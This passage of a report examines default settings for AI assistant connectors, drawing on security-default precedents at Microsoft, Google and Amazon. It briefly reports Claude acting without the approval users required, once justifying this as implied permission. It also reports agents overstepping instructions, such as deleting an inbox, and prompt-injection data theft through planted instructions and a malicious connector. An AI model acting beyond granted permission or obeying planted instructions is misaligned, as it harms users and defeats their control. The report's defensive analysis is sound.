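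A person who reads the permission requests might add a good deal of protection. In a separate test Anthropic reported in March, auto mode let through 17% of a small sample of 52 overeager actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. In these cases, the reviewing model usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a project's history. Only the user knows for certain what the instruction meant. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

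Prompts are most useful when the decision depends on something only the user knows, the action is hard to undo, and the question comes up rarely enough to get the user's attention. Sending a contract to a new address meets all three conditions. A search of the user's own files usually meets none of them, although the 2025 attacks on ChatGPT stole data through such searches. A prompt before every search would be a weak defence because users would see so many, whereas blocking the route by which the data leaves doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

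Users need to know whether an assistant will ask for permission, but in the spring of 2026 they sometimes couldn't tell. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Claude created an email draft without asking, even with a permission set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it replied that their request had implied permission. They found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser on OpenAI's computers, opened Gmail without offering any permission settings for the browser, although ordinary ChatGPT asked before similar actions.

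An unsent draft does little harm, and both companies have since changed their products. But a user who has chosen "Needs approval" could reasonably assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears.

### Do people take access back?

Someone who approves a connection too readily can still remove it later. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 432 Google users, then invited some of them back for a second survey, which 214 completed. Participants in the second survey installed a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their Google account, so the researchers could ask about real apps instead of relying on participants' memory alone.

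Of these 214 people, 143 had given at least one third-party app access beyond simple sign-in. Among the 143, 56% said they rarely reviewed which apps had access and 24% said they never did. The researchers showed each person up to three of their own apps. A third couldn't remember authorising at least one of them, and about half hadn't known that at least one could reach their account data. Several had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access.

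People also often didn't know whether they had connected an app. In the first survey, nearly half said that they had never given a third-party app access to their Google account or weren't sure. Of the 95 who returned for the second survey, 52 had done so. A company that asks its staff which AI tools they have linked to their work accounts will probably get incomplete answers, so checking the list in Google's or Microsoft's console would be more reliable.

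Participants were much more inclined to keep an app they had used recently or found useful. For an AI assistant, the connections people are most likely to forget are therefore those they tried once, which carry the risk of a stolen token and provide no benefit.

After looking through their apps, 95% of participants said they would like a reminder to review them at least once a year. Agreeing to this in a survey is easy, and the researchers did not check whether people would act on a reminder. Balash and colleagues also suggested that Google could cancel an app's access automatically after a period of disuse, which would work even for people who ignore reminders.

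The participants were younger than the general population, and many of their apps were games that could only record scores and achievements. People might monitor an assistant more closely if it can read their mail. But the researchers cautioned that participants may have given the answers they thought were expected, in which case the true rate of review could be even lower. There seem to be no comparable figures for how often people disconnect an AI assistant from their accounts.

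Some products also make it difficult to withdraw access. Michael and Roesner could not find a way to revoke access to a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for working with files on a computer. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened from the app's history. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were to restrict the app through the operating system, where possible, or to uninstall it.

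## What happens when a supplier tightens a default?

Most customers keep a stricter default, and the kind of attack it targets usually becomes less common. More than 80% of Microsoft's new business customers left a stricter sign-in setting on. After Microsoft began blocking macros, the small programs that automate tasks in Office documents, criminals nearly stopped emailing files that contained them, but switched to other kinds of file within months. When Amazon blocked public access to new cloud storage by default, the share of storage open to the public barely changed.

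There seem to be no published before-and-after figures for connectors in AI assistants, so the evidence has to come from changes like these. An important difference is that adding a second step at sign-in leaves the product working as before, while an assistant without connectors can't find the file its user asked for.

| Change | Before | After | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sign-in for organisations, October 2019 | A second step was off unless an administrator turned it on | On for new tenants | Over 80% of new tenants kept it, with 80% fewer compromises than elsewhere |
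| Google's two-step verification, 2021 | Off unless the user turned it on | Google turned it on for over 150 million people | 50% fewer compromised accounts |
| Office macros in files from the internet, 2022 | Ran after one click on a warning | Blocked, with no button to run them | About 66% fewer macro attachments in attack campaigns, mostly before the block reached users |
| Amazon's S3 storage, April 2023 | Private, but scripts could create storage without a block on public access | Block on for all new storage | Public share went from 1.5% to 1.48% |

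### A second step at sign-in

Multifactor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In 2017, only 0.7% of monthly users of Microsoft's identity service for organisations had it, according to Microsoft (2023). Microsoft made it free for every customer in 2018, but the figure rose to only 1.8% over the next year. In October 2019, Microsoft started turning on "security defaults", a package that includes multifactor authentication, for new tenants. Use passed 25%, helped by changes in working life during the pandemic, and reached 37% by November 2023.

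The effect of a default was given earlier as 1 − *d* − *u*. Here *d*, the share of new tenants that turned the protection off, was under 20%. If *u* was close to 1.8%, the default determined the outcome in nearly 80% of tenants. This estimate is rough because Microsoft counted users for one figure and tenants for the other.

In 2022 Microsoft extended the package to older tenants. Their administrators saw a prompt at sign-in and could accept, postpone for up to 14 days or refuse. More than 94% of these tenants kept the protection. But Microsoft chose tenants that had never changed a security setting and began with those least likely to have trouble, so the high figure is unsurprising.

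The effect on security is harder to measure. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, wrote that protected organisations had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's tenants overall. The following year Microsoft gave the same percentage but compared protected tenants with those that lacked security defaults. Neither comparison was a trial, and the protected tenants were often small and simple. Some of the others used multifactor authentication through a different Microsoft feature. Security defaults also require newer sign-in protocols, so the difference can't be attributed to multifactor authentication alone.

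The second login step does protect accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity and estimated that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22%, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that multifactor authentication lowers the risk.

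Google published less detail about its results. *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* (Mardini and Kim, 2021) announced that Google would enrol another 150 million people in two-step verification by the end of 2021, choosing accounts that already had suitable backup methods. In February 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts "among those users" but did not explain how Google had measured it. That wording suggests a comparison of the same people before and after enrolment. SC Media instead reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. If SC Media is right, part of the difference may come from how Google chose the accounts, since people who had set up backup methods may already have been more careful.

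Both companies were adding a protection that took little away from customers. Administrators had a much stronger reason to change the old connector default, and about three-quarters of OpenAI's enterprise customers had turned on at least some connectors by late 2025, compared with the 1.8% who used free multifactor authentication. An "off" default will therefore keep few organisations from using a popular connector, but it should be much more likely to stay in place for connectors that nobody is asking for. Google's choice of accounts suggests that an assistant's supplier could start by switching off connectors that no one in a workspace has used for months, which would hardly affect customers.

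### Attackers moved on from macros

For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files whose macros installed malware. Office showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button, so the attacker only had to persuade the recipient to click it. Under the new default, the warning on a file from the internet doesn't have that button. To run the macros, the user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", or an administrator has to trust the file's location or publisher, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Organisations could already block these macros by policy, so the change mattered most where nobody had chosen a setting.

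The best-known result comes from the email security company Proofpoint, whose *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns using VBA, the main type of macro, in the first month and about 21 in the last.

However, the 66% can't measure how well the block protected people. Even users of the preview version first got the block in April 2022, more than six months into Proofpoint's nine-month measurement period. After a false start, Microsoft began the lasting rollout to Office's main release channel only on 27 July 2022, and some enterprise customers didn't get it until January 2023. Attackers probably changed their methods in advance, because Microsoft had announced the block in February 2022 and a similar one on an older type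 of Excel macro the previous October. There were also so few campaigns that one criminal group could change the totals. For example, Proofpoint attributed a jump in Excel macros in March 2022 to the group behind the malware Emotet.

Later figures are better evidence that the change lasted. IBM (2024) found 93% less spam with malicious VBA macros in 2023 than the year before, and almost none after March. Proofpoint also reported that macros had barely appeared in its 2023 data, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023).

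Attackers switched to other file types. While macro attachments were falling, Proofpoint saw campaigns using container files, such as ISO and RAR, and Windows shortcut files rise by nearly 175%. Windows marks a downloaded file as coming from the internet, and Office checks for that mark before blocking a macro. Containers got around the new block because the mark was applied to the container and not to the document inside it.

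Microsoft fixed part of this problem in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups then used ISO files much less. Early in 2023, several groups spent about three months sending malicious attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM thinks they stopped because Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside OneNote documents. Attackers then turned increasingly to web links and PDFs, which companies can't ban because ordinary business depends on them. Some exploited an Office flaw that Microsoft had patched in November 2017, hoping to find customers who had never installed the update. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in one month.

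Proofpoint and IBM counted malicious emails and campaigns, so their figures don't show whether fewer computers were infected. Criminals presumably have to spend time and money inventing new methods every few weeks, but some of those methods still led to ransomware.

This is the closest of the four cases to connectors, because some businesses need macros to do their work. Microsoft kept macros available and blocked only those in files from outside. An assistant could similarly keep the mailbox connected but refuse to open web addresses after reading a stranger's email. The container trick shows how such a rule could fail. If an employee saves a stranger's attachment to a shared drive, the assistant may later treat it as the company's own document. To prevent this, the supplier would need to record where text came from and keep that record through every copy.

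Attackers would probably adapt to stricter connector defaults too. They could steal tokens from the companies that hold them, or target agents that use a web browser and need no connector.

### Public storage that stayed public

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Careless owners have caused many large leaks by making buckets public. Buckets had always started private, as InfoQ (2022) noted. Those created on Amazon's website also started with a block that stops owners from making them public by accident, but those created by scripts and other programs did not. In April 2023 Amazon extended the block to every new bucket, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, but left existing buckets unchanged.

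Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) measured the outcome among thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring software. In a year, the share of buckets with a block on public access rose from 73% to 79%, which cut the unprotected share by more than a fifth. The share that were public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%, so most of the new protection probably went to buckets that would have stayed private anyway. Many of the public buckets may have been open on purpose, for example to hold images for a website. Without the new default, the public share might have risen.

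Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure storage in November 2023, and the public share fell from 5% to 2.6%. Datadog thinks the new default is the likely reason. The default could explain the whole drop only if about 48% of all containers were both new and private, assuming older ones were as likely to be public as before. Only 42% of containers had public access blocked, and some owners had presumably blocked it themselves. Something else probably contributed, such as owners making old containers private or a change in Datadog's customers.

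The number of customers with a strict setting can therefore be a misleading measure of how much safer they are. The same could be true of connectors. In the earlier worked example, an "off" default reduced availability far more than it reduced connected accounts.

A default that applies only to new customers also spreads slowly. Amazon had started turning on a protection against credential theft by default in one popular operating system for its rented servers. Datadog found that the protection was compulsory on 42% of servers started in the previous two weeks but only 10% of those more than a year old. Many owners of older servers could have made it compulsory without disruption. Across all servers, 32% enforced it, yet 70% had used only the safer method it requires for two weeks. If an assistant's supplier tightened connector access only for new workspaces, a company that signed up years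 earlier could keep access it no longer used.

Customers also keep loose defaults, including in AI services. Microsoft automatically creates long-lived access keys for customers who build on its Azure AI models, and 97% of organisations leave this default unchanged, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Only 17% of organisations that use Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, use its long-lived keys. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two services have different customers and an organisation can leave a key in place without using it. But an attacker can still steal an unused key, much as they could exploit a forgotten connection to an assistant.

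### What it costs to start with access off

A tighter default makes the assistant less useful. In a course for administrators, Anthropic describes enabling a group's first connector as one of the most effective steps in introducing Claude, because members no longer have to paste in their documents. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and it benefits when customers use Claude more. The loss also comes at a bad time for the supplier, when new users are deciding whether the product is any good.

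A supplier can face complaints even over a change with a clear security benefit. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported that Microsoft withdrew the macro block from Office's main release channel in July 2022, citing customer feedback, and resumed it later that month. In other cases, the expected backlash doesn't happen. When Microsoft required backup identity checks on all its consumer accounts in 2013, some of its teams expected users to hate them. According to Microsoft, hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention improved by more than 5%. Unlike the macro block, however, the checks didn't take any features away from users.

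Opening access later is usually easier than withdrawing it. Anthropic warns administrators that removing a connector or its write actions breaks whatever members have built on it, while adding access disrupts nobody. This favours starting with strict settings, particularly for write actions. A supplier with a loose default will also find it increasingly hard to tighten as more customers come to depend on it.

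Microsoft found a way to reduce this disruption in 2023, when it introduced new sign-in policies for existing tenants. For 90 days, the system recorded what each policy would have done but did not enforce it. An assistant's supplier could do the same for connectors and show an administrator, for example, that a stricter setting would stop four people from using Dropbox and nobody from using Notion.

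Administrators also have to do more work. Weinert pointed out that many companies have no security specialists and often no IT team. Turning on multifactor authentication for these companies spared them a decision, whereas turning connectors off leaves them to decide which ones to allow. In a twelve-person firm, the owner may have to spend an evening reviewing connectors, or the staff go without them.

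If a company of 500 wants everyone to use three connectors, an administrator has to enable them, and employees also have to complete 1,500 individual sign-ins. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes central authorisation, which removes those sign-ins but also connects people who may never use the connectors. Limiting central authorisation to groups that need the data would avoid much of that extra exposure.

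### When staff use a personal assistant

A strict default in the approved assistant can backfire if staff link their work accounts to a personal AI assistant instead, where the company's settings don't apply. Vercel's breach began with a similar link to an AI product the company hadn't bought.

The connection can be accidental, as when someone with two Claude accounts is signed in to the wrong one. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* gives the example of a person who connects their work Gmail to a personal Claude account, but no figure for how often this happens. OpenAI also gives an example but no figure.

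Blocking an assistant's website doesn't solve the problem if the company uses the same assistant. On the community forum of the software company Atlassian, the user 김지호_정보보호사무국_ (2026) pointed out that personal and company accounts both use claude.ai, so a domain filter can't separate them. The user asked for a way to let only chosen Claude organisations reach Atlassian's data.

Software that looks for unapproved AI tools has a similar limit. Microsoft (2026) offers administrators a preview page called Shadow AI, which detects seven agents on company devices, including the desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but can block only OpenClaw. The page shows how many people and devices use an agent and, with an additional network service, how much data it sends. An administrator who knows that someone runs Claude on a laptop can't tell from that whether they have linked a work mailbox to it.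 The page also requires an E5 enterprise licence and two other Microsoft products for managing and protecting devices, which many small firms won't have.

A company with ChatGPT Enterprise could make its own estimate by comparing Google's console with its ChatGPT workspace records. If the console lists 80 employees who have given ChatGPT access to their work accounts, and the workspace records list connections for only 60 of them, up to 20 may have connected from outside the workspace. Some of those 20 will just have old permissions that nobody has removed. The comparison would also not cover other assistants.

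### Restricting company accounts to the company's assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic both let Enterprise customers stop people from connecting company accounts to outside workspaces. The company first proves that it owns its email domain. Suppose Alice then opens her personal Claude account and tries to connect her work Gmail. During sign-in, Google identifies the account to Anthropic. Because the address belongs to the company's domain, Claude blocks the connection and displays a message directing her to use her organisation's Claude account.

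The suppliers' versions differ in how a company gets them and which services they cover:

| | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn it on | Ask OpenAI's support team, naming the domain and the apps | An owner switches it on in the settings |
| Services covered | 29, including GitHub, Dropbox, SharePoint and Teams | 21, including Canva, HubSpot and Microsoft 365 |
| Existing connections | Stay connected | Stay connected |

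Fewer companies will probably use OpenAI's version because they have to ask support for it, and people tend to leave defaults unchanged. A company also has to know that the option exists and name the right apps. If it lists Google Drive but forgets Slack, staff can presumably still connect Slack to a personal account.

Both restrictions apply only to new connections, so they are most useful to a company that turns them on before its staff start experimenting. An administrator who turns one on later also needs to remove the old connections. The company that runs the app can usually revoke them, but this may also disconnect people who had linked their accounts to the approved workspace, and they would have to sign in again.

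Anthropic acknowledges other gaps. If a service doesn't reveal which account someone is connecting, as with some educational Canva accounts, Claude allows the connection. Administrators aren't alerted when Claude blocks an attempt, so they can't use the restriction to learn how common such attempts are. Employees can still connect a private Gmail account to the company's Claude workspace. Anthropic describes the setting as protection against accidents, since someone determined to take a file out can download it and upload it elsewhere.

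These restrictions cover a gap in Google's and Microsoft's controls. A company that approves ChatGPT in Google's console so that its ChatGPT workspace can read Drive has probably also approved it for employees' personal ChatGPT accounts, because both appear to Google as the same outside app. Only OpenAI knows which workspace a request comes from. But OpenAI's restriction doesn't cover Claude or a small supplier like the one in the Vercel case. For those, the company needs Google's console to block unapproved apps.

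Anthropic has a stronger measure called domain claiming, which closes personal Claude accounts registered under a company's email domain and lets their owners move much of their work into the company's workspace. A company can't undo domain claiming after enabling it. The measure doesn't affect accounts that employees opened with private email addresses, which the connector restriction covers. On the cheaper Team plan, administrators can stop people from opening new personal accounts under the company's domain, according to Anthropic, but they can't claim existing ones or use the connector restriction.

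### Between "on" and "off"

Suppliers don't have to choose between turning every connector on and turning every connector off. Five intermediate defaults would each reduce a different part of the risk:

| Default | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Mistaken or malicious edits, deletions and messages in the app | Theft of data that the assistant can read |
| A vetted starting set | Access through obscure or untested connectors | Attacks through popular ones |
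| A forced choice at setup | Access that no administrator knows about | Hurried choices, and connectors released later |
| Member requests | Availability of connectors that nobody wants | Requests that an owner approves without checking |
| Access by role | Connections by people whose jobs don't require them | Attacks on people whose jobs do |

Read-only access sacrifices the least function for the protection it provides. Anthropic advises most organisations to start with it, and to add write actions for a group only after the group's work has shown that it needs them and the person responsible for data risk has agreed. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a company gives every group read-only access to its files and internal wiki, and lets only the engineers' assistant write to the ticketing system, where the engineers file tickets all day. Read-only access would have limited the damage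 from an agent that deleted an inbox, but not the thefts that researchers demonstrated against ChatGPT in 2025, because those used searches. It also does little to limit the harm from a stolen token unless the supplier narrows the token's scopes.

A vetted starting set protects mainly against connectors like the unofficial Postmark connector, whose developer secretly copied users' emails. Mail and file storage connectors are the most likely to be in the set because most customers want them, and the 2025 demonstrations used those connectors. Checking that Google Drive's connector is genuine doesn't make a stranger's document in Drive safe to read. Vetting would protect users better if the supplier also chose the starting actions carefully and tested which connectors are dangerous together.

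With a forced choice, an administrator can't finish setting up a workspace without deciding about connectors. This reaches people who keep a default because they have never seen the setting. Microsoft's prompt to older tenants was close to a forced choice, although the protection turned on if the administrator did nothing for 14 days. Microsoft could recommend the same answer on multifactor authentication to nearly everyone, but the right answer for a connector depends on what the company keeps in the app. A new customer may also not yet know who will use it. An administrator faced with 40 connectors at setup will probably look for a button that accepts them all. A short question about mail, files and chat, with read-only access as the suggested answer, would be easier to consider carefully.

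Member requests let administrators put off deciding on a connector until someone has a reason to use it, and then ask that person what they are trying to do. In Claude, an organisation's owners can approve a request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests for that connector. Approval adds the connector for the whole organisation, so in a company of 500, one person's request could make it available to 499 others unless the owner also limits it to a group. Requests only work if somebody answers them promptly, because staff who wait three weeks are more likely to turn to a personal account.

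Granting access by role limits how much data is at risk. If only the sales team can connect the customer database, an instruction planted in an engineer's email can't make the engineer's assistant search it. Restricting a connector to fewer people also makes it less likely that someone connects it carelessly, but the risk doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people, because those who keep access are the ones who will use it. Administrators have to keep the groups up to date as people change jobs.

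Combining requests with read-only access would suit a small firm best, since there is no work to do until somebody wants a connector, and mistakes cannot alter anything. A larger company could add roles, so that each approval covers only the group that asked. Neither arrangement stops an assistant from sending out what it has read, so the supplier would still need to limit which web addresses the assistant can open.
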